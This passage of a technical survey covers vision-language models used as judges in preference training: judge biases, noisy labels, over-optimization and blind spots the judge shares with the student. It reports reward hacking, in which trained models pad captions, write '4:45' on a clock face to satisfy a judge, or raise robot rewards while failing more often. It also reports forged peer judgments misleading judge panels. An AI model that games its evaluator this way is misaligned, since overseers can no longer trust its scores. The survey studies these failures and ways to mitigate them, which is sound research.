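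Zou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers with its bias toward more informative ones. GPT-4o was 33 points more accurate when people preferred the longer answer than when they preferred the shorter one. The corresponding gap for informativeness was 59 points, and it fell to 44.6 points when the two answers were nearly equal in length. Matching lengths, as RLAIF-V does across its dataset, therefore removes only part of the informativeness bias.

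Shuffling the order and taking a majority vote helps only if a judge is right more often than wrong. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points when Li and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to five. A judge that errs on most pairs would be expected to get worse with more votes. If each vote independently has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five votes is right only 32% of the time.

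Lee and colleagues tested for self-preference by comparing the scores that judges gave to answers from three models, including the judges' own answers. Judges tended to score their own answers higher. Self-preference matters most when a judge compares its own answers with those of other models, as GPT-4V did for VLFeedback. In self-feedback, both answers come from the judge, so a preference for its own style favors neither. The judge may still miss errors that it would make.

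### What larger and newer judges still get wrong

Larger judges improve most at recognizing what is in the image. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL made errors on 74.1% of pairs about counting, and the 72-billion-parameter version on 55.9%. On reasoning pairs, errors fell with size by only 6 points on average across model families. Larger judges also did better on some of Multimodal RewardBench's questions about social bias. When the question is whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, the correct answer is that the photograph doesn't show it. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 preferred that answer in 20.9% of the pairs, the 90-billion-parameter version in 52.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 94.5%.

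Judges' tendency to ignore the image is harder to fix. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 0.566 over MM-JudgeBias's nine changes, only slightly above the 7-billion-parameter version's 0.539, and LLaVA-Critic-72B did slightly worse than its 7-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o's informativeness bias was about as large as that of LLaVA-1.6-34B, a much weaker model.

Among the strongest judges in these tests, which date from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reliably penalized answers that belonged to another image, while GPT-5.1 usually did not. Since all three are highly capable, how developers train a model may matter more for this weakness than its general ability. Extended reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's average from 0.815 to 0.858, but Qwen3-VL-8B did better without it.

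### Judges trained without human labels

Most of the trained judges above learned from preferences that people or stronger models had supplied. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained Llama-3.2-11B as a judge using only its own output:

1. For open questions, the model writes an answer and then makes a worse version of another of its answers by inserting errors, such as a wrong number or attribute.
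2. For questions with short answers, it answers repeatedly. If at least five answers agree, the most common one becomes the preferred answer and a different one becomes the rejected answer.
3. The model judges each pair in both orders and explains its choice. Lin and colleagues keep only the pairs it gets right both times.
4. They train the model on those explanations, then repeat the whole process with new pairs and the new judge.

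After four rounds, average accuracy across VL-RewardBench's three categories rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but below GPT-4o's 62.4%. Accuracy on hallucination pairs rose from 30.4% to 51.4% overall but fell from 52.9% after the second round to 42.6% after the third, so the number of rounds can matter a great deal. On Multimodal RewardBench, the average rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%. Most of the gain came from short questions about images (56.5% to 68.9%) and much of the rest from knowledge (50.6% to 55.6%), while safety hardly improved.

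The method cannot check whether the original answer was right. If the image shows a red banana but the model writes "yellow banana", and the inserted error changes "yellow" to "red", the correct answer gets the worse label. The filter in the third step won't catch this mistake, because a model that misidentifies the banana as yellow will confirm the wrong label whichever answer comes first.

Li, Fan and Brantley (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, avoid part of this problem by starting from web captions. They leave Qwen3-VL unchanged and train only a linear scorer, with a few thousand parameters, on the model's internal signals. The scorer learns to rate a caption above an altered copy of it. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the scorer beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, using about a thousandth of the compute needed for fine-tuning.

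The scorer worked best when it read an intermediate layer, scoring 5.8 points higher than when it read the last one. This fits the earlier finding that a correct answer can appear midway through a network and then disappear, but choosing the layer required labeled data. When the researchers trained two scorers on separate halves of the captions, they tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. A developer who wants a judge to reduce hallucination therefore can't rely on its overall benchmark score.

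## What does training do with a weak judge's errors?

Two equally accurate judges can have very different effects on a student, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. Random errors are equally likely for every pair of answers, so they largely cancel out over many pairs. Systematic errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, which the student learns as if it were part of the goal.

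### Random errors weaken the preference

Suppose an ideal labeler would choose the better of two answers with probability $p$, and the judge's labels differ from the ideal ones only because each flips with probability $e$. The probability that the label favors the better answer is then

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

The first term covers correct choices that did not flip, and the second covers wrong choices that a flip happened to correct. With unlimited data, DPO brings the student to the point where

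$$\beta\,[\,d(y_b) - d(y_o)\,] = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Here $y_b$ is the truly better answer, $y_o$ is the other one, and the right-hand side is the log-odds of $p'$. If $p$ is 0.95 and no labels flip, the log-odds are 2.94. If a fifth of the labels flip, $p'$ falls to 0.77 and the log-odds to 1.21. The student still learns to prefer the red banana to the yellow one, but less strongly. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same relation between flipped labels and what DPO learns.

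The formula can also be written as $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$, so the direction of the preference stays the same as long as $e$ is below one half. More data can compensate for the weaker signal. Where the true preference is slight, the student needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as it would with error-free labels, or 2.8 times at an error rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

Liang and colleagues also point out that DPO gives wrong labels extra weight once the student has learned the right answer. Suppose the left-hand side of the equation above has reached 2 in favor of the red banana. A pair that wrongly favors yellow then has a weight of 0.88, while a correct pair has 0.12, so one wrong label offsets about seven correct ones.

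Experiments on text models suggest that training still works when many labels are randomly wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) took the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, flipped a chosen share of the resulting labels, and trained a much smaller model on them with DPO. The win rate was how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training. Below an error rate of 30%, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at an error rate of 45%, but not at 50%. A win rate counts only whether an answer is better, not by how much, which may be why weakening the preference lowers the win rate little until the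 preference is almost gone.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports an even smaller effect from flipped labels on a planning task. DPO raised a text model's win rate against PaLM 2-L from 47.7% to 83.0% with 10% of the labels flipped, and to 79.6% with 30% flipped. This may help explain why claim checking reduced hallucination so much in Yu and colleagues' experiment, even though they first reported a pairwise accuracy of only 70%.

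### Systematic errors change what the student learns

Now suppose a judge is again wrong about 20% of the pairs, but favors long answers. The worse answer is longer in a fifth of the pairs, and the judge mislabels 60% of these and 10% of the rest. With $p$ at 0.95, $p'$ is 0.86 for most pairs but 0.41 for those in which the worse answer is longer. The student learns to prefer the worse answer in those pairs, and more data reinforces that preference.

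Error rates within such groups can exceed one half. GPT-4o was right about two thirds of the time overall, but it chose wrongly in 74% of the pairs where people rejected the fuller answer.

A judge's consistent error does harm when it depends on something the student can change, such as the length of its answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless consistent error, in which a judge adds the same amount to every score and the ranking stays the same.

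Rewarding length can make image captions less accurate, because longer captions tend to contain more hallucinations. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the gain from human feedback in one experiment on text models, but there is no directly comparable result for vision-language models. *CapRL* (2025) reports that captioning models trained with a vision-language judge learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long or short captions, and that training was unstable.

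### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a model's score keeps improving while its answers stop improving or get worse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. In over-optimization, the score is a flawed measure of the goal, so it can mislead even on new examples.

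In best-of-N selection, quality can rise and then fall as N grows. Suppose 49% of a student's captions are accurate, 49% have an obvious mistake, and 2% are long and full of invented details. The judge ranks accurate captions above those with obvious mistakes but scores the invented ones highest. The chance that the selected caption is accurate is then $0.98^N - 0.49^N$.

| Captions to choose from | Chance that the selected one is accurate |
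|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |

A small selection mostly removes obvious mistakes, but a selection of 64 includes at least one invented caption 73% of the time. The judge's score for the selected caption rises as the selection grows.

The best-known measurements come from text models. In 2023, Leo Gao and others found that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as optimization becomes stronger, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey adds that DPO, which has no separate reward model, shows a similar decline in quality when the student moves far from its reference model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

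Random label errors can also lead to over-optimization. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Dubois and others in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which people disagree. Best-of-N selection made answers worse once N exceeded 16, probably because a reward model fitted to noisy labels turns random errors into consistent ones, giving the same answer the same wrong score every time.

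Outcomes also depend on which score the training uses. In *MEND* (2026), training an image generator to maximize an aesthetic predictor's score raised that score from 5.2 to 9.7 in 200 updates, but every other measure of image quality collapsed. When the training instead used PickScore, which predicts which images people prefer, most of the other quality measures were still rising slightly between updates 150 and 200, but the images had become much less varied.

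An average success rate can hide the effects of a judge's errors. In the robot tasks of *CriticHack* (2026), training on a visual reward raised the overall success rate but made one kind of failure more common. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies vision-language models directly, with tasks that include safety questions about images. It describes how training can raise the reward while making a model's reasoning less faithful to the image, and measures the gap between the reward and the intended goal.

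### When preference training makes a vision-language model worse

Ordinary DPO sometimes increases hallucination in vision-language models, even when the training pairs were made to reduce it. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on 8,000 pairs, some from RLAIF-V's dataset and others built with its method. The hallucination rate fell from 40.4% to 34.5% on AMBER but rose from 59.2% to 65.8% on MMHal-Bench, an increase of about six answers. On a test of reading text in images, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 29.0%. The researchers attribute this drop partly to the test's long instructions, which a small model may follow less well after such training. DPO barely changed the hallucination rates of the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

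Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found similar setbacks with 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from a model with a degraded view of the image or contained deliberately inserted errors. Few of these pairs should be mislabeled, so a judge's mistakes are an unlikely cause. Qiu and colleagues argue that the student learns mostly from easy pairs, in which the two answers differ obviously, and too little from difficult ones.

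Their method estimates how easy each pair is from two gaps between the preferred and the rejected answer. One is the gap in CLIP's image-text similarity, and the other is the gap in the log-probability that LLaVA assigns to the answers. After rescaling both gaps to lie between 0 and 1, as $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{m}$, they multiply DPO's $\beta$ by

$$\hat{\beta} = 1 + \frac{a_c\,\hat{c} + a_m\,\hat{m}}{a_c + a_m}$$

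where $a_c$ and $a_m$ are the shares of pairs that CLIP and LLaVA rank correctly. If the two are equally accurate, an easy pair with gaps of 0.9 and 0.7 gets a multiplier of 1.8, and a hard pair with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 gets 1.2. A higher multiplier makes the loss level off after a smaller change in the student, so training moves on from easy pairs sooner.

| Student and measure | Untrained | DPO | DA-DPO |
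|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER responses with hallucinations | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on GQA (questions about objects and their relations) | 62.0% | 45.3% | 59.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, AMBER responses with hallucinations | 33.9% | 45.7% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, AMBER responses with hallucinations | 70.4% | 59.0% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, share of AMBER's objects mentioned | 74.8% | 66.5% | 64.1% |

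DA-DPO did better than DPO on hallucination in all three students, but some of the contrasts are weaker than they look. The 7-billion-parameter DPO model, whose GQA score fell so far, was another team's published model. After DPO, the 13-billion-parameter student lost only two points on GQA. It also mentioned many more objects, which gave each response more chances to include a false one, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.6%.

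DA-DPO assumes that the labels are mostly right. It gives hard pairs more influence, including any that are mislabeled, and a weak judge makes most of its mistakes on hard pairs. Qiu and colleagues trained separate students on four groups of pairs, sorted by gap. They report that the group with the smallest gaps was not the most useful and suggest that it contained mislabeled pairs. The evidence is mixed, though, because when they sorted the pairs by CLIP's gap, the smallest-gap group produced the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench.

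### Giving doubtful labels less weight

A judge with noisy scores errs most often when two answers are nearly equal in quality. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The judge then picks the worse answer 44% of the time when the true scores differ by 0.2, but only 8% of the time when they differ by 2.

Dropping near-ties therefore removes many wrong labels. When Gao and colleagues simulated this kind of error, keeping only pairs with confidence above 0.8 improved the results at every error rate, even though it discarded more than half of the data. The filter did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 0.99 hurt the results because too few pairs remained. But the confidence scores came from the model that defined the correct labels, and a developer with only a weak judge has no such model.

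Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use the weak judge's own confidence instead. They work only with text. A small model learns from human preferences to score answers, then labels new pairs for a larger student. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the small model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. A score difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10.

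A larger judge would not have helped much here. Agreement with human labels rose only from 62.5% for a judge with half a billion parameters to 65.7% for one with 7 billion. Using the labels selectively had a bigger effect. Afzali and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter student and the half-billion-parameter judge, measuring how often a separate reward model scored the student's answer higher after preference training than before.

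| Labels used | Average over three dialogue datasets |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 60.4% |
| All of the weak judge's labels | 60.8% |
| The 30% with the highest confidence | 66.9% |
| All labels, weighted by confidence | 72.7% |

These figures come from single runs. The human-label result is 61.8% in one comparison and 71.1% in another, though both appear to use the same models and dataset. That difference is larger than the gap between filtering and weighting. With 14-billion-parameter students, weighting raised the average only from 74.8% to 75.6%, and the unweighted labels came from a less accurate kind of judge.

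Confidence weighting also assumes that the judge's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If a vision-language judge labeled every banana yellow with near-total confidence, its errors on green bananas would get almost full weight, and weighting would make the training signal worse in those cases.

### Correcting for random flips

Other methods change the loss to allow for random flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract part of the loss that the opposite label would have produced:

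$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - e\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the pair as labeled, and $\ell(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the labels swapped. Averaged over random flips, the swapped terms cancel and the correct loss remains. This works only if the developer knows $e$ and $e$ is the same for all pairs, so the loss cannot correct a judge's preference for long answers. When Afzali and colleagues applied this loss to weak labels without confidence weights, it did no better than ordinary DPO. They had set $e$ to 0.1, although their judges disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs.

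*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tested a different robust loss, which raised accuracy at predicting preferences from 55.2% to 58.8% when 40% of the labels were flipped. The loss also raised accuracy from 63.6% to 66.2% with no added flips, so much of the improvement did not depend on the flips. The paper suggests that the original labels already contained errors.

Liang and colleagues' method reduces the weight of pairs whose label strongly contradicts the student and discards those with the highest loss. They report that its win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of the labels were flipped. The method is risky for a student that hallucinates. If the student confidently predicts that a red banana is yellow, a correct label in favor of "red" looks like a mistake, and the method may discard the pair that would help the student most.

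### Repairing systematic errors

Combining judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each independently wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. A majority vote works even against a systematic bias, as long as the other judges don't share it. In DA-DPO, the hallucination rate on AMBER was 31.9% with CLIP's gap alone, 29.9% with LLaVA's alone, and 28.0% with both, though the two models were estimating difficulty, not choosing the labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence from text models that ensembles reduce over-optimization but don't eliminate it.

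Developers can counter a known bias directly. *CapRL++* (2026) adds a length penalty to the reward because a captioning model could otherwise score well by padding its text until it covered the test questions. CLIP-DPO keeps only pairs that are far apart in CLIP's ranking but similar in length, according to *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025). The first condition removes near-ties, and the second limits the length bias.

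More precise questions can also make a judge's errors harder to exploit. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), an image generator had to produce an analog clock showing 4:45, and a vision-language judge checked whether it did. The search found images with "4:45" written on the clock face, which the judge accepted. Splitting the question into several simpler ones and adding up the results proved more robust but required more calls to the judge.

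Developers can also rely less on the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. The researchers drew one of 75 candidate actions at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations for every type of judge error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

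## What happens when the judge and the student make the same mistakes?

Developers can correct a judge's preference for long answers because they can measure length. It is harder for them to correct a kind of error that the student makes and the judge fails to detect, because the preference data contain no sign of it. The scores the judge gives can rise throughout training while these errors persist or become more common.

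### What a blind spot does to the labels

Suppose two captions of the kitchen photograph differ in one claim. One calls the banana red, which is true, and the other calls it yellow. A judge checks the claims one at a time. Over many pairs like this one, it rejects a share $f$ of the false color claims and a share $t$ of the true ones. If its verdicts on the two captions are independent, the true caption wins with probability $f(1-t)$ and the false one with probability $t(1-f)$. The remaining pairs are ties, which do not become training data. The odds that a label is correct are therefore

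$$\frac{f(1-t)}{t(1-f)}$$

These odds are better than even only if $f$ is greater than $t$.

| Judge | False claims rejected ($f$) | True claims rejected ($t$) | True caption wins | False caption wins | Correct labels among the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the error | 70% | 10% | 63% | 3% | 95% |
| Cannot detect it | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| Expects yellow bananas | 5% | 30% | 3.5% | 28.5% | 11% |

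The second judge labels these pairs at chance, so the student learns nothing about the banana's color, however many pairs it sees. The third judge teaches the student the wrong color, because about 89% of its labels favor the false caption. It often rejects "The banana is red" and rarely rejects "yellow" because bananas in such scenes are normally yellow. With unlimited data, the preference that DPO learns equals the log-odds that the judge favors the true caption, which is 3.0 for the first judge, 0 for the second and −2.1 for the third.

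The third judge could still have high overall accuracy if it checks everything except unusual colors well. But its feedback on color would not be useful if it rejected 25% of the false color claims and 30% of the true ones.

Real captions differ in several claims, and the ones the judge can check usually decide which caption wins. Suppose a student makes ten false claims per hundred, and the judge can detect six of them. If training removes five of those six, the errors the judge can detect fall by 83%, but the total falls by half. The errors it can't detect make up 80% of those that remain, up from 40% before training.

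A model that judges its own answers can catch some of its errors. In Chen and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 rejected about 39% of its hallucinated objects when asked about them directly. But that figure is an average, and for some groups of objects the model might reject real ones as often as hallucinated ones, or more often.

### Where shared mistakes come from

If an image encoder gives two different pictures nearly the same vectors, the language model has little information to tell them apart. In 2024, Tong and others collected pairs of images that look different to people but get similar vectors from CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA. A student and a judge that both use CLIP are likely to fail on the same pairs, even if their language models differ. In self-feedback, the student and judge always share an encoder.

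Models can also make the same mistakes even when their encoders work well. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision-language model can fail to recognize a concept that its encoder and language model have both learned, if that concept is missing from the paired images and text used to connect the two components. Two models trained on the same captions and instruction data would then fail on the same concepts.

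They trace such failures to differences in how vision and language models organize concepts. In one example, a vision model gave two city photographs a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum, but a text model gave their captions only 0.44. One caption mentions red double-decker buses, and the other mentions an old building with a spire. For two photographs of small birds, the captions had a similarity of 0.97 and the images −0.06. Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because pictures and captions contain different information. However, their proofs concern linear translations between the two, and many connectors, including Qwen3-VL's, have two layers and can learn more complex translations.

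Language habits are another common source of shared mistakes. Gideoni and colleagues cite a finding that models miscount the legs of a three-legged chicken because they rely on the knowledge that chickens have two. A judge with the same habit would accept the student's answer of "two" and might reject a correct answer of "three".

*Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) offers some evidence of how common this is among judges. It analyzes 1,632 wrong verdicts by seven judges, each from a different company, that compared answers about images. In 61.5% of these cases, the same judge also chose wrongly when it could not see the image. Some of this overlap is coincidence, since judges without images were only 66% accurate and would have been wrong about a third of the time anyway. In another 22.5%, the judge correctly answered a direct question about the disputed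 detail but still chose the wrong answer.

The judge and the student can also learn the same mistakes from a shared teacher. LLaVA-Critic learned from GPT-4V and GPT-4o, so if its student has learned from captions by either model, the critic may miss errors that both learned from that teacher.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The best measurements come from text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent is

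$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $k$, and if they are identical, it equals 1. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

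Choosing judges from different companies did not help. A panel with the best judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors of any pair. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. But Kohli got about the same result (1.99) on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the correct choice is fixed. Panels of ten people, simulated from the human answers to the original questions and to two similar sets, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

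Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a lower average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when those judges came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what such similarity does to training. Their measure of similarity builds on error consistency:

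$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

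In one experiment, students of 7 to 9 billion parameters learned from labels produced by models of 1 to 3 billion, in 12 combinations and on 15 language tasks. Students improved less on tasks where their errors had resembled the supervisor's before training (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Much of this relation reflected differences in accuracy between student and supervisor, and with those held constant the correlation was −0.35, weaker but unlikely to be chance.

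The students also learned some things they did not already know. Goel and colleagues compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels. On questions that the copy got wrong and the weak supervisor got right, the weakly supervised student was right 42% of the time. A supervisor with different strengths can therefore add knowledge as well as bring out what the student already has.

Supervisors that make different mistakes from their students may become harder to find. Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Judges also gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

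These three studies measured errors on text only. Shu tested images and also reported correlated errors among judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) also used images, but measured which captions judges prefer. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 photographs and scored all the captions. Every model rated its own captions higher than the judges did on average, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favored captions from related LLaVA models, and Koyama and colleagues suspect that reused connectors and overlapping instruction data are the cause.

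In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own caption much higher than the other judges did, although the caption contained a hallucination. But a judge may favor familiar wording without having missed the same visual details, so these preferences are only indirect evidence that the judge and the student make the same visual mistakes.

### A hint from RLAIF-V's results by category

If self-feedback leaves shared errors in place, a student that judges itself should improve least on the tasks where its visual perception is weakest. Yu and colleagues report results by category for OmniLMM 12B, which was trained on its own judgments. The table shows its trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V on the test questions of their benchmark, RefoMB.

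| Category | Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 61 | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Coarse perception | 50 | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Creative writing | 33 | 43.9% | 54.0% |
| Text reading | 28 | 33.9% | 32.1% |
| Reasoning about relations | 38 | 35.5% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning about attributes | 32 | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Logical reasoning | 8 | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Reasoning about time | 11 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

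Text reading was one of the model's weakest categories before training, and it did not improve. A blind spot could explain this, since a model that misreads a sign when describing it may also misread it when checking the description.

The numbers are too small to show this, though. The fall in text reading amounts to half a question, while the gain in fine-grained perception amounts to seven questions. On the 11 text-reading questions in RefoMB's development set, the win rate rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Over both sets combined, the text-reading win rate barely changed (31.8% before and 32.0% after), while the win rate in fine-grained perception rose from 54.5% to 68.3%.

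A blind spot is only one possible explanation. The student may have misread the text in every answer it sampled, or the training prompts may have included too few images with text. General perception also hardly improved, though the model was already good at it.

One result, however, suggests that the trained OmniLMM has some ability to recognize a correct reading. When it chose the best of 16 answers using its own score, its win rate on text reading rose to 39.1% over both sets. But the improvement is only about three questions out of 39.

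For comparison, LLaVA 1.5 7B, whose labeler was the stronger LLaVA-NeXT, raised its win rate on the same text-reading questions from 28.6% to 34.3%, a gain of about two questions. The labeler's verdicts on individual claims about text would be more informative than any of these win rates, because they would show $f$ and $t$ directly.

### Using a labeler that sees differently

A judge with a different encoder may detect errors that come from the student's encoder. Gideoni and colleagues measured how much models differ in which COCO images they treat as similar. The difference between CLIP's image encoder and DINOv3, a vision model, was about eight times the difference between two sizes of DINOv3. Some of that gap may arise because one model gives higher similarity scores overall, so the gap does not measure how many errors a different encoder would expose. Kohli's results for models from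 different companies also suggest that changing the encoder might leave shared language habits in place.

Specialized tools such as object detectors can check the student's claims more independently. A text-recognition program could similarly check claims about what a sign says, although it may miss small or blurred text.

Where a judge is known to be misled, replacing it with a better tool helps more than combining the two. Suppose the third judge from the first table, which rejects 5% of false claims and 30% of true ones, checks claims about text on signs. Suppose also that a text-recognition program rejects 60% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. If the developer adds up the rejections from both, 76% of the labels are correct, compared with 97% if the program alone decides these claims.

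Letting judges consult each other is less promising, since Shu found that they often accept a false statement presented as another judge's view.

### Altering the image to expose missed evidence

*Perception Before Supervision* (Venkatraman, Thawakar and colleagues, 2026) has a model find its own blind spots and then train on them. The paper defines a blind spot as a region of an image that the model doesn't use when given the full picture but can use when the region is enlarged. This definition is narrower than that of a blind spot shared by the judge and the student, which may also involve evidence that neither model can extract.

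The model writes a detailed question about an image and answers it. It then proposes regions that might matter, and the method adds regions from two regular grids. For each region, the model computes its answer probabilities for the full image, for an enlarged crop of the region, and for the full image with the region blurred. A region counts as a blind spot if it meets three conditions:

$$D(p_{\text{crop}}, p_{\text{full}}) \ge \tau_1, \qquad D(p_{\text{blur}}, p_{\text{full}}) \le \tau_2, \qquad H(p_{\text{crop}}) < H(p_{\text{full}})$$

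$D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are fixed thresholds, and $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer.

Suppose the kitchen has a jar with a small label, and the question is what the jar contains. With the full image, the model gives "sugar" 50% and "salt" 40%. Blurring the label barely changes these probabilities, so the model was not using it. With an enlarged crop of the label, "salt" rises to 90%. The label region therefore meets all three conditions.

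In a test on 500 images, cropping and blurring arbitrary regions changed the model's answers by similar amounts (0.359 and 0.387), and cropping made the model less certain on average. For regions that met the conditions, cropping still changed the answers substantially (0.265), but blurring barely changed them (0.016).

During training, the student sees the full image. The loss moves the student's predictions for each token toward those it would make with the crop and away from those it would make with the blurred image. Venkatraman and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct gained 3.6 points on OCRBench, a test of text reading, and 3.4 on MMStar's questions about fine-grained perception. The method did better than six other self-improvement methods across 12 benchmarks. OmniLMM's self-feedback, by contrast, seems to have helped least with text, although the two models and methods are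 too different to compare directly.

The method does not check whether the answer from the crop is correct. A crop can remove context and make the model more confident in a wrong answer. If the encoder cannot distinguish two details at any size, zooming in will not expose the error. Nor will it help if the model expects bananas to be yellow and calls a red one yellow even in close-up. Crops can therefore correct failures of attention, but probably not errors caused by the encoder or by strong prior expectations.

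### Checking samples by hand

People can look for blind spots by checking a random sample of the claims the judge accepted, sorted by type. If 5% of the accepted claims about text are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Measuring $f$ and $t$ takes more work because people must also check claims the judge rejected. With 200 false claims of one type, the estimate of $f$ is accurate to within about seven percentage points.

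People would have less to review if they checked only the cases on which several judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, those cases would have included about 90% of the panel's mistakes. But the judges agreed on the wrong answer for 29 of the 1,000 questions, which is the kind of mistake a shared blind spot would produce. People should therefore also review some cases on which every judge agrees.

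### Measuring the overlap before training

To test this directly, researchers would identify the errors a student and its labeler share, train the student, and check which errors remain. Goel and colleagues did something similar with text. They compared how similar the student and labeler were before training with how much the student later improved. But they compared whole tasks, and their students learned to reproduce labels instead of learning from preferences between their own answers. Yu and colleagues compared the kinds of questions on which different vision-language models hallucinate, which doesn't show whether the models fail on the same images.

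In the missing experiment, a student would first describe a fixed set of images, and people would mark each claim as true or false and record its type. Several labelers would then check the same claims, which would give $f$ and $t$ for each labeler and claim type. A separate copy of the student would learn from each labeler's preferences between the same pairs of answers. Afterwards, people would mark the claims in each copy's new descriptions.

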